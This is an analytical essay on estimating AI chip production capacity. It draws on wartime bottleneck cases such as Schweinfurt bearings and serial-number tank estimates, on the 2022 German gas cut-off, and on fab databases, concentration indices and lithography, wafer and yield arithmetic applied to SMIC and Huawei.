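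Ball bearings looked like an ideal bombing target because aircraft engines, tanks and machine tools all need them to reduce friction between moving parts. About half of Germany's supply came from one town, Schweinfurt, according to Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution*. Losing that supply should have stopped a large share of German arms production if the need for bearings was fixed and the factories had none in reserve. Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, dismissed bearings and similar bottlenecks as "panacea targets". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* argues that his objections had more to do with his preference for other targets than with the limits of his aircraft.

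American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in August and October 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) found that in September, bearing production there fell to 35 percent of its pre-raid level. Yet it found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. German manufacturers used up large stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to take other kinds. The government spread production across more sites, and many machines had survived under the wrecked buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level.

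The economist Mancur Olson drew a general lesson from such cases, which the economic historian Mark Harrison explains in a column for VoxEU. Olson criticised methods of choosing targets that assumed industries use inputs in fixed proportions, such as Leontief's input-output tables. Under that assumption, losing a single essential good would be crippling, but Olson thought this conclusion came entirely from ruling out substitution. A country under attack can use the remaining bearings where they matter most and move workers and machines from less important industries to replace the lost capacity, though it then makes less of something else. Olson later applied the argument to Britain, which depended heavily on imported food and still survived three major wars.

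The Schweinfurt raids show that a country can survive a temporary loss of half its supply of an input. They are weaker evidence about a permanent loss, because the bombers did not return for four months after the October raid, which gave the Germans time to recover. Substitution also uses up resources. Harrison and Voth found that Germany kept up arms production by shifting the burden to civilians, until it could get no further sacrifices from them and output began to fall. The bearings case gives analysts reason to check how large the stocks are and how long a redesign would take before declaring an input binding.

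### The German gas cut-off

Germany provided a more recent test in 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, gas supplied 26.7 percent of Germany's primary energy and 55 percent of that gas was Russian, so Russian gas supplied about 15 percent of the country's primary energy. In March a group of economists estimated that a sudden stop in Russian supplies would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of its output. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, warned that entire branches of industry would have to close. He called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work, according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy.

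Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. *The Power of Substitution*, by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, reviews the forecasts of the cutoff's effects. Two of the three had worked on the original estimate. Imports from other countries replaced much of the Russian gas, and Germany cut its total gas consumption by about 20 percent. Industry cut its own by 26 percent. If industry had needed gas in fixed proportions, its output would have fallen by about a quarter. Industrial production as a whole fell only slightly, though energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals shrank considerably, and the country had a mild recession.

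The economists who expected adaptation were therefore much closer to the outcome than those who expected collapse. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees but adds that the forecast assumed the government would let higher prices discourage gas use. A price cap that removed the reason to save gas could have produced a worse result. He also notes that the shock may have been severe for BASF even though it was mild for Germany. A country's AI chip industry is closer to BASF than to the German economy, because it makes a narrow range of products and has few possible ways to make them. Moll and colleagues suggest that the episode holds lessons for a break with China or Taiwan. It may hold lessons for total national income, but it is weak evidence about how many AI chips a country could make without Taiwanese fabs, because Germany could buy other gas and there are few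 other fabs to buy from.

### Estimating tank production from serial numbers

In all these cases, the analysts tried to predict output from inputs. During the Second World War, a group at the American embassy in London instead measured German output directly, using the serial numbers on captured equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) explain the method in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*.

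Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures a random sample of them. The highest number in the sample is a minimum for total production, and the spacing of the numbers suggests how much higher the total is likely to be. The usual formula is

total ≈ M + M/N − 1

where M is the highest serial number seen and N is the number of tanks in the sample. Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016) gives an example with five captured tanks, numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. The numbers are on average about 89 ÷ 5 = 17.8 apart, so the last tank built is probably about that far above 89. The estimate is 89 + 17.8 − 1, or about 106 tanks.

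Five tanks still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true total were 106, the standard error of the estimate would be about 17 tanks. With a sample of 20, it would be less than 5 tanks. The total can't be lower than 89, the highest number seen. If it were higher than about 160, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no number above 89.

The conventional estimates came from counting tanks on the battlefield and secretly watching factories. After the war, analysts could check both methods against German records. Statistical Consultants Ltd gives the results for three months:

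| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four to nine times actual production. The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high in the first of the three months and within 10 percent in the other two. From June 1940 to September 1942, the serial-number estimates averaged 246 tanks a month, compared with 245 in the records and about 1,400 in the conventional estimates.

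Interpreting the serial numbers was harder than applying the formula, because factories used codes, left gaps in the numbers and shared sequences with other firms. According to Stratigery's *Economic Intelligence*, Ruggles and Brodie devote much of their paper to decoding the formats and finding out which company had made each item. They applied the method to tyres and to V-1 and V-2 missiles as well as tanks. The method works only if the numbers follow a known pattern and the captured items are close to a random sample. A manufacturer that knows about it can defeat it by numbering its products at random.

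Serial numbers also can't show which input limited production, because they measure only output. They can, however, be used to check an estimate based on inputs. An analyst in 1942 who had estimated German tank production from steel or factory space could have compared the result with the serial numbers to see whether it was off by 10 percent or by a factor of five.

### Missiles and shells

Studies of limiting inputs returned when wars in Ukraine and Iran used up Western stocks of munitions. Rumbaugh and Karako examined the American supply chain for interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, in *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a June 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each interceptor needs at least one solid rocket motor, a casing packed with propellant. They concluded that these motors were a bottleneck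 across the missile industry, according to ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. The Pentagon expected to receive more than 2,100 interceptors in 2027, about 70 percent more than before, but motor production was growing too slowly to keep up.

The propellant is mostly ammonium perchlorate, a bottleneck because only one company makes it in the United States. The data firm Govini called this a "single point of failure", according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). Govini also found that different motors depend on many of the same small suppliers, so analysts who estimate production one missile at a time can count the same propellant twice. They could easily make the same error with chips by assigning all of a country's memory to each chip designer in turn.

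Northrop Grumman, one of the two main American makers of large and medium-sized motors, disagrees with the CSIS report's diagnosis. In ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*, the company argues that it has plenty of room to expand and that suppliers won't invest without longer government contracts. Both sides have a financial interest in the question. Northrop would benefit from longer contracts, and the CSIS report received funding from Raytheon, a missile maker, and from two newer motor companies, Ursa Major and X-Bow.

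The disagreement is about whether the cause is weak demand or scarce supply, which the MCC also tries to separate in its growth studies. A separate CSIS analysis, *Last Rounds?*, gives some support to Northrop's view by attributing low missile deliveries in the near term to small orders in earlier years. But JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) estimates that, even if Congress paid for everything at once, the United States would need roughly 3.5 to 6 years to build the stocks of four key missiles that its defence strategy requires. Weak past demand seems to have caused the motor shortage, which will last because building plants and qualifying suppliers takes time.

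In Europe, the scarce input for artillery shells is nitrocellulose, a propellant made by treating cotton with acid. The European Policy Centre's *Running on empty* found that European producers also make it in civilian plants designed for inks and lacquers, which have difficulty meeting military standards. Companies are converting some of these plants anyway. The arms manufacturer CSG told the Kyiv Independent that starting explosives production from scratch in Europe was practically impossible because approvals take a long time and the technology is scarce.

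Russia expanded faster because it had idle factories to restart. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, these restarts accounted for most of the growth in output in 2022 and 2023, and only later growth required large investments. Russia made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025. It had started the war with a stockpile of up to 20 million rounds, which would have lasted about 11 months at the peak rate of 60,000 a day, even with no production. An estimate of Russian production based on the number of shells fired in early 2022 would therefore have been several times too high.

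### What carries over to AI chips

The wartime finding that applies most directly to chips is that lead times are long. American munitions output peaked almost two years after Pearl Harbor, despite nearly unlimited money, and metal allotted in one quarter became weapons only several months later. Chips take months to pass through a fab, and the fab itself takes far longer to build. An estimate of next year's chip output should therefore be based mainly on equipment that already exists or is on order.

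The wartime record on converting civilian plants is mixed, which is a reason to examine each type of plant separately. American truck production did not jump after Pearl Harbor, as production of most other munitions did, because the army had already been buying trucks straight from civilian assembly lines. Aircraft production needed new factories. Ordinary DRAM lines lack the equipment to stack HBM, and are probably more like the ink and lacquer plants that now make propellant than like truck or aircraft plants.

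German stockpiles of bearings and Russian stockpiles of shells hid shortages for months, and China's stockpile of foreign memory and logic dies can likewise hide a shortage in its chip production.

Yields are a bigger problem in measuring chip production than they were in wartime planning. Waste was also high in the 1940s. The Civilian Production Administration minutes record that 73 percent of the steel used to make aircraft engines ended up as scrap, with a range of 66 to 83 percent across 22 engine types. But companies making the same engine wasted similar amounts, and the government could ask them for the figures. By contrast, two fabs can get very different yields from the same chip design, and outsiders usually don't know either yield.

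Chip designs also change quickly. American shipyards became much more productive largely because they built the same cargo ship over and over. Fabs also improve with practice, but Nvidia replaces its leading chip every year or two, and some of the learning starts again with each new design. A forecast that applies a mature chip's yield to its successor will probably be too high, at least for the first few months.

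The most important difference is the dependence on foreign companies that have no competitors. The United States of 1942 made most of its own steel and machine tools. Germany could replace Russian gas with Norwegian gas, and the United States can pay for a second domestic ammonium perchlorate plant. China cannot buy an EUV machine from ASML at any price while the export ban holds. Olson's argument still applies in part because SMIC can use DUV machines instead, but doing so tends to lower yield as well as slow production, which directly reduces the number of chips.

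## Counts of factories, wafer capacity and chip designers

Most published comparisons of national chip industries add up a country's fabs, wafer capacity, chip companies or patents without modelling how these combine into finished chips. More careful estimates often start from the same counts, so any errors carry over.

### Fab databases

SEMI, the chip industry's global trade association, maintains one of the main lists of fabs, World Fab Watch, and updates it every quarter. The list covers more than 1,500 fabs and gives each one's location, size, technology and expansion plans. The analysis firm TechInsights sells a similar list of fabs that use 12-inch wafers. For its survey of the world's fabs, the OECD merged these lists with an older one and used company accounts, interviews and news reports to correct them. The resulting database has 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were producing chips,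 53 were under construction and 54 were planned.

The database gives each fab's size in wafer starts per month. That figure doesn't account for the type of chip, the size of the dies or the share of them that work. It also has no error margins. Many entries are educated guesses by the data companies, and the OECD argues that a confidence interval around a guess would be meaningless.

China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States hold 87 percent of the world's wafer capacity, and ten companies hold about half. The OECD also divides capacity by chip type, but it counts the full capacity of a fab that can make several types under each one. This double counting matters little for AI chips, because 96 percent of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic (finer than 20 nanometres, by the OECD's definition) make nothing else. The same is true of more than 88 percent of the 79 fabs that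 can make ordinary DRAM or flash memory.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines many counts into a single score. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, scored 25 countries in five technologies for Harvard's Belfer Center. Their semiconductor score has nine components:

| Component | Weight | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and tools | 32.5% | Market share in chip design, design software and licensed designs |
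| Economic resources | 20% | Public funding and industry revenue |
| Human capital | 20% | Leading research papers and patents |
| Manufacturing | 10% | Share of wafer fabrication capacity |
| Equipment | 7.5% | Share of the market for chipmaking machines |
| Assembly and testing | 2.5% | Share of packaging and testing capacity |
| Materials and wafers | 2.5% | Market share |
| International role | 2.5% | Membership of chip alliances and open-source design groups |
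| Regulation | 2.5% | Whether the country has a national chip policy |

On each measure, the country with the lowest value gets 0, the one with the highest gets 1, and the rest fall proportionally in between. The weighted sum of the components gives a score out of 100. The United States comes first, followed by China, Japan and Taiwan. South Korea is fifth, according to the country report in the Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025).

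The OECD's figures work like a simpler index with one indicator, in which every wafer of the same area has the same weight. Patents are another common indicator. NCSES's *Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the American government's science statistics agency, counts the semiconductor patents that the United States granted in 2022 by where the inventors lived. On these measures, the four main countries rank as follows (wafer figures are in millions of 8-inch equivalents per month):

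| Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center semiconductor score | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
| American semiconductor patents | United States (3,674) | Taiwan (3,262) | South Korea (2,723) | China (2,165) |
| Advanced logic wafers | Taiwan (1.55) | United States (0.84) | China (0.39) | South Korea |
| Mature logic wafers | China (4.23) | Taiwan (2.48) | United States | South Korea |
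| DRAM and flash wafers | South Korea (4.58) | China (2.37) | Taiwan | United States |

Each of the four comes first on at least one measure, so the choice of measure largely decides the winner.

Taiwan ranks fourth in the Belfer Center score, behind Japan, even though it makes most of the world's AI chips. TSMC alone makes nearly all the cutting-edge ones, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). Manufacturing counts for only 10 percent of the score, and China leads that component because it covers fabs of every generation. Rosenbach and colleagues write that China faces extreme challenges in overtaking Taiwan and South Korea in advanced chips, but no component separately measures advanced manufacturing or HBM.

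A bigger problem is that the score is a weighted sum, which treats its components as perfect substitutes, the opposite of the Leontief function. A country that led the world in everything else but had no fabs would score 90 out of 100, although it couldn't make any chips at home. Users can change the weights on an online dashboard, but any set of weights still lets a strong component make up for a missing one. Allowing this substitution may be reasonable for the index's purpose of comparing countries' technological power, since a country with strong designers can often buy the rest, but it makes the score a poor guide to how many chips a country could produce.

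### The case for counting

Counts have advantages. Anyone can recalculate the Belfer Center score with different weights, and a wafer start means the same thing in every country. An engineering model needs yields and tool counts that companies keep secret, so counts are the only measure available for most countries. However, the OECD's agreements with the data companies allow it to publish only totals, so outsiders can't check its entry for a particular fab.

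Wafer counts also give a rough upper limit on a country's mobilisation ceiling. China's advanced logic capacity of 390,000 8-inch equivalents a month is about 173,000 12-inch wafers. If the figure is right, China's existing fabs could not start more AI logic wafers than that each month, even if they stopped making every other advanced processor. The true ceiling would be much lower because some of those lines are too old to make a competitive AI chip.

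Over longer periods, skills and older plants matter more than this year's output, and inventories include both. Rosenbach and colleagues observe that the countries that overtook earlier leaders in advanced chipmaking were already established in simpler chips. China has also gained skills by hiring. Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* cites a 2019 report that estimated more than 3,000 engineers had moved there from Taiwan, equivalent to nearly a tenth of Taiwan's semiconductor research workforce. A model of this year's wafers and memory stacks would leave out what those engineers might make possible in five years.

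Skills are hard to count, though. In 2020, 210,000 students graduated in China with semiconductor-related degrees, but fewer than 14 percent of them, about 29,000, went into the industry. A count of graduates would have overstated the number of new workers by a factor of about seven. Patent counts leave out unpatentable practical know-how, which is some of the most valuable knowledge in a fab.

Counting is most useful for monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that governments could track AI chips more reliably than they could find secret data centres, partly because the chips' supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could record chips at the fabs, then use cameras or location-reporting hardware to check that they stay where their owners say they are. The OECD's database lists only 48 advanced logic fabs, so inspectors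 could feasibly visit them all.

Such a scheme needs a complete list of fabs more than it needs accurate capacities, and the length of that list depends on which fabs it is meant to cover. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) names only three companies that can compete at the most advanced nodes: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Inspectors who covered only those companies would miss SMIC, and so most of China's domestic AI chip production. The OECD's broader category would include SMIC, but the database gives no chip type for 375 of the fabs in that category. Most of these are probably irrelevant to AI, but someone would have to check them.

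### Older processes and mixed fabs

China has roughly a quarter of the world's wafer capacity, and nearly all of it makes older kinds of chips, as Tiffert points out. According to the OECD, China has about 11 times as much mature logic capacity as advanced, while Taiwan has only 1.6 times as much. Chinese foundries could have about 30 percent of global foundry capacity by 2031, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, but that share would be a poor measure of their AI chip output. Market shares differ greatly from wafer shares because advanced wafers sell for much more. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book about the country's chip industry, puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at more than 78 percent.

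According to the OECD, a fab set up for analog or power chips cannot produce advanced logic or memory. Most of China's wafer capacity is in older lines that can't easily be converted, so it couldn't be mobilised to make AI logic chips in the near term.

The data don't allow a separate count of wafers made at 7 nanometres or below. Many fabs run several processes at once, and the OECD writes that there seems to be "no consistent breakdown of capacity by feature size within each fab". SEMI gives one feature size per fab, often the finest that the fab can make. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and 30,000 at 14, SEMI's list could show all 40,000 at 7 nanometres, four times the true figure. TechInsights gives a range of sizes with rough shares, but the two sources often disagree. For Samsung's foundry business, SEMI includes 9- and 11-nanometre processes that aren't on Samsung's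 website, and leaves out the 4-, 5-, 7- and 14-nanometre processes that the website lists.

These problems tend to inflate estimates of capacity at the finest nodes, but for China an opposite error may offset some of this. Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they can do, and the OECD thinks their total wafer capacity is probably higher than its own estimate. In some cases, commercial databases added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. SMIC never announced its first 7-nanometre chips, and outside analysts discovered them only after they went on sale in 2022. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the OECD's figure of 390,000 could be too high or too low. An estimate of SMIC's AI chip output has to start from evidence about SMIC's own production lines.

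### Many designers, one foundry

Counts of chip designers are even less informative about production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), a July commentary in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, describes SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. If that is right, a sixteenth designer would raise the count by 7 percent without increasing output. Output might even fall, because SMIC would have to use some of its wafers to test and debug another design.

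Chip designers are numerous partly because starting a design company costs much less than building a fab. Design firms accounted for 67 percent of venture capital deals in China's chip industry in 2020, and fabs for less than 2 percent. Subsidies inflated the numbers further. In the first ten months of 2020, 58,000 companies in China registered as chip-related businesses, many of them after hastily rebranding from other industries. Even the serious designers didn't add to domestic production. By one estimate that Tiffert cites, about a dozen Chinese companies were producing 5-nanometre designs by 2022, using American software and Taiwanese foundries.

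Counting designers can also mislead, because one designer may sell more than all the others combined. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) puts one company's share of the world's AI accelerators at about 86 percent. That company is evidently Nvidia. A count of designers would make China, with 15, look far stronger than the United States, where one firm makes most of the sales.

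The 15 Chinese firms are still useful evidence about which inputs are scarce. When many designers compete for the same foundry's wafers, those wafers probably have a high shadow price. But this competition doesn't prove that logic is the binding constraint on finished chips, since the same firms may also be short of HBM.

Wafer counts also overstate how much capacity the United States has available for AI chips. More than half of American wafer capacity belongs to companies that make only their own chips, so a designer like Nvidia can't place orders there. In an emergency the government might be able to redirect some of this capacity, but much of it makes memory or analog chips and could not produce AI processors.

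### Unfinished fabs and missing steps

Counts based on announcements include fabs that may never open. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* lists more than 170 notable investments and updates for 2025, at every stage from funding pledges to working plants. Companies and local officials announced more than 110 new fabs in China between 2014 and 2021, with $196 billion of promised investment, but dozens never appeared.

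The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin. In 2018, officials in Wuhan broke ground on a site that was supposed to have China's first 7-nanometre line and a 14-nanometre line, each producing 30,000 wafers a month. The company received over $2 billion and hired a former chief operating officer of TSMC and more than 100 of TSMC's engineers. One co-founder turned out to have only a primary-school education and a false identity. When the project collapsed in 2020, no building was complete. If the planned wafers were 12-inch, the two lines would have produced the equivalent of 135,000 8-inch wafers a month, about a third of the advanced logic capacity that the OECD now records for all of China.

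Plans made in good faith can also stall. The OECD mentions Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, among projects that data companies once expected to open and later marked as delayed or on hold. This risk matters a great deal for American figures because the United States has 0.62 million wafer starts of advanced logic planned or under construction, compared with 0.84 million in production. Counting this unfinished capacity would raise the US total by 74 percent.

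A completed fab can also be of limited use to a country that lacks the capacity to package its chips. The OECD's database measures capacity only up to the finished wafer, so a new logic fab in Arizona adds to the American total even if its dies have to go abroad for advanced packaging, which the United States has little capacity for. The OECD admits that comparing wafer capacity alone is becoming inadequate as chip designs depend more on particular packaging processes, and it may extend the database to packaging.

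### Concentration by production step

Measures of market concentration are a halfway method between counting and limiting-factor analysis. They still rely on shares, but they treat each production step separately, so a strong position in design can't hide a weak one in packaging. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

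Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each step in the supply of AI:

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
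|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three: 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | Top firm: 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | ASML: 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The packaging figure is 0.9² × 10,000. It is a minimum because it leaves out the squares of the smaller firms' shares. If one rival had the remaining 10 percent, the index would be 8,200.

A high score shows that a supply chain is fragile, because one company's failure or one government's decision could stop production. It doesn't show that the input is in short supply today. If TSMC and its rivals all doubled their packaging capacity, the index would still be 8,100. In the invented country, memory limits production and a quarter of the packaging slots are idle. If three equal firms made the memory and one firm did all the packaging, memory would score only 3,333 and packaging 10,000. Losing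 the packaging firm would stop production, but giving it more machines wouldn't increase output.

Akimitsu also explains why a rise in an input's price may do little harm, even if the input comes from only a few sources. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the total cost by only about 1 percent. For example, some chips need tiny amounts of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. Buyers could afford to pay much more for it, so the danger is losing the supply altogether.

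The index also describes the world market, and a particular country may not be able to buy from all of it. Two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean, so the market is more concentrated by country than by firm. American export controls cut China off from all three, so a score of 4,174 overstates the choice available to a Chinese chip designer.

Electricity, by contrast, is in short supply even though no supplier dominates. A typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, and Akimitsu calls this queue a binding constraint on building data centres. Market shares would not reveal this shortage, because it is caused by slow approval and construction.

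## Estimating logic output from lithography tools, wafers and yields

To estimate how many AI chips a fab could supply, engineers calculate how many wafers its lithography tools can process, then how many working dies those wafers will yield. Most of the steps are multiplications, so an input that is 30 percent too high usually makes the final estimate 30 percent too high.

### From tools to wafers

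A wafer goes back to a lithography tool each time the fab needs to print another pattern on it, and each visit is one exposure. The number of wafers that a set of tools can handle is

wafers per month = tools × wafers exposed per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of time that a tool is running. Suppose a fab has 20 DUV tools that each expose 200 wafers an hour and run 80 percent of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so the tools can make 2.34 million exposures a month. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the fab can process 58,400 wafers a month.

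The type of tool affects how many exposures a wafer needs. According to Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, DUV tools commonly use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. They add that immersion DUV tools use the same light as dry ones but can print smaller patterns because they have a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer.

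According to TrendForce (2026), an immersion tool can print the features of a 28-nanometre-class chip in a single exposure. The densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip can need several exposures, a form of multi-patterning, and every extra exposure uses tool time. Suppose the 40 exposures in the invented fab include ten layers that need two exposures each. If a denser design needs four exposures for each of those layers, the total rises to 60, and the same tools can process only 38,900 wafers, a third fewer.

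Multi-patterning can also reduce the number of good dies on each wafer. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack explains that each new pattern has to line up with everything already on the wafer, so small errors accumulate. Designers can leave more space around the features to allow for these errors, but this makes the dies bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Mack says that when EUV was new, the industry reckoned that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV was cheaper once it replaced four.

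Some kinds of multi-patterning rely more on etching and deposition machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined cross-sections of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made on N+3, its densest process. They inferred that SMIC had printed guide lines 128 nanometres apart, then deposited and etched material around them to form four lines for every guide, 32 nanometres apart. This takes fewer exposures than printing every line directly, but many more etching and deposition steps. A fab that uses it heavily could run short of etching machines before lithography tools. The formula assumes that the fab has enough of every other kind of machine, so it gives an upper limit.

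### EUV tools per gigawatt

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, used this arithmetic to estimate how many AI chips the world's EUV tools could support. Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, measured the chips by the electricity that a data centre full of them would need, and took Nvidia's Rubin generation as his example:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.
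2. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, and about 20 of them use EUV. The 55,000 wafers therefore need 1.1 million EUV exposures.
3. The 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
4. An EUV tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time, which comes to 590,000 exposures a year.
5. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds to three and a half tools.

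Patel doesn't say how the remaining 900,000 exposures divide between 5-nanometre logic and memory. If the 5-nanometre wafers also needed 20 exposures each, they would account for 120,000, leaving 780,000 for memory, or between four and five per DRAM wafer. Memory would then take almost 40 percent of the EUV time needed to make an AI chip, so memory makers and logic fabs are competing for the same machines.

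Three and a half tools can supply a gigawatt of chips every year for as long as they last. Yearly production therefore depends on the installed stock of tools, which Patel put at 250 to 300. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could support 71 to 86 gigawatts a year. He put ASML's 2026 shipments at about 70 tools, which would add about 20 gigawatts to that yearly limit.

Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, that would take 70 tools, or about a quarter of the world's stock. Because 70 also happens to be the number of tools shipped in a year, someone who mistook shipments for the stock could conclude that these data centres needed every EUV tool in the world.

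Patel expects ASML to ship 80 EUV tools in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. The stock would then be about 700 tools, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. ASML shipped only 44 EUV tools in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so Patel's forecast requires a sharp increase. Even if shipments stayed at 48 a year, the stock would grow to about 515 by the end of 2030, enough for 147 gigawatts a year.

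These totals assume that phones and computers get no EUV time, which Patel acknowledges is unrealistic. For simplicity, he also ignores the higher speed of newer tools. At 150 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.7 tools. The result can't be converted directly into H100-equivalents, because a more efficient chip does more work per gigawatt.

Dylan Patel predicts that EUV tools will be the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why chipmakers couldn't then go back to their old 7-nanometre fabs. The A100, a 7-nanometre Nvidia chip, has about a third of the 16-bit arithmetic speed of an early Blackwell. Dylan Patel answered that the difference in actual use is much bigger, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. In one test of serving speed, he said, Blackwell was about 20 times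 as fast as the H100's generation, although its arithmetic was only two or three times as fast.

That example is weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds. Patel notes that the two generations use the same process node, so the 20-fold gap must come from networking and other design choices. He accepts that designers could bring some of these, though not all, to a new 7-nanometre chip. Old fabs would therefore be a poor substitute for EUV, but they could still add useful computing power if buyers were desperate enough.

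### From wafers to working dies

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ (4A) − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies. For a die of 666 square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80.

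Some of the whole dies will have defects. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the Poisson distribution gives the share of dies that have none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is in square centimetres. Because the area is in the exponent, yield falls steeply as dies get bigger. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these work, the defect density is

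D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per square centimetre

An 800-square-millimetre die on the same process would then have a yield of only about 12 percent:

e^(−8.0 × 0.26) ≈ 0.12

The 70 percent is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Applying the same defect density to four sizes of die gives these results:

| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
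| 137 (phone processor) | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| 666 (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 (near the maximum) | 64 | 12% | 8 |

The table shows why Huawei might prefer smaller dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the change to improve yield, because many of the older dies came from TSMC and the new ones depend on SMIC. At this defect density, a wafer of the smaller dies produces more than twice the area of working silicon.

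The Poisson formula often underestimates the yield of big dies. Defects tend to cluster on a few dies, which leaves more dies with none. Designers also include spare circuits, so a die with one fault can often still be used in a product.

A denser process fits more dies on each wafer. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's basic logic cells on N+3 are 9.5 percent smaller in each direction than on its previous process, so the same cell takes up about 18 percent less area. But a new process usually has more defects at first, and tighter patterns can need more exposures, so moving to one may reduce output for a while.

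### SMIC's output in 2026

Outsiders don't know how many immersion tools SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, so estimates for China usually start with wafers. The researcher Erich Grunewald did this in a 2026 model of China's AI chip supply. He took 60,000 wafer starts a month as SMIC's advanced capacity, gave 75 percent of them to Huawei, and assumed that Huawei used half of its share for AI chips. With dies of 666 square millimetres, the calculation goes like this:

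1. 60,000 × 12 = 720,000 wafers a year
2. 720,000 × 0.75 = 540,000 for Huawei
3. 540,000 × 0.5 = 270,000 for AI chips
4. 270,000 × 80 = 21.6 million dies, before any losses

Reports put SMIC's yield on such dies at 35, 40 and 65 percent, which would mean 7.6 million, 8.6 million and 14 million working dies respectively. Grunewald's median was about 9.4 million, which implies a yield of a little over 40 percent. Each 910C needs two dies, so the median is enough for 4.7 million chips before packaging losses, if nothing else runs short.

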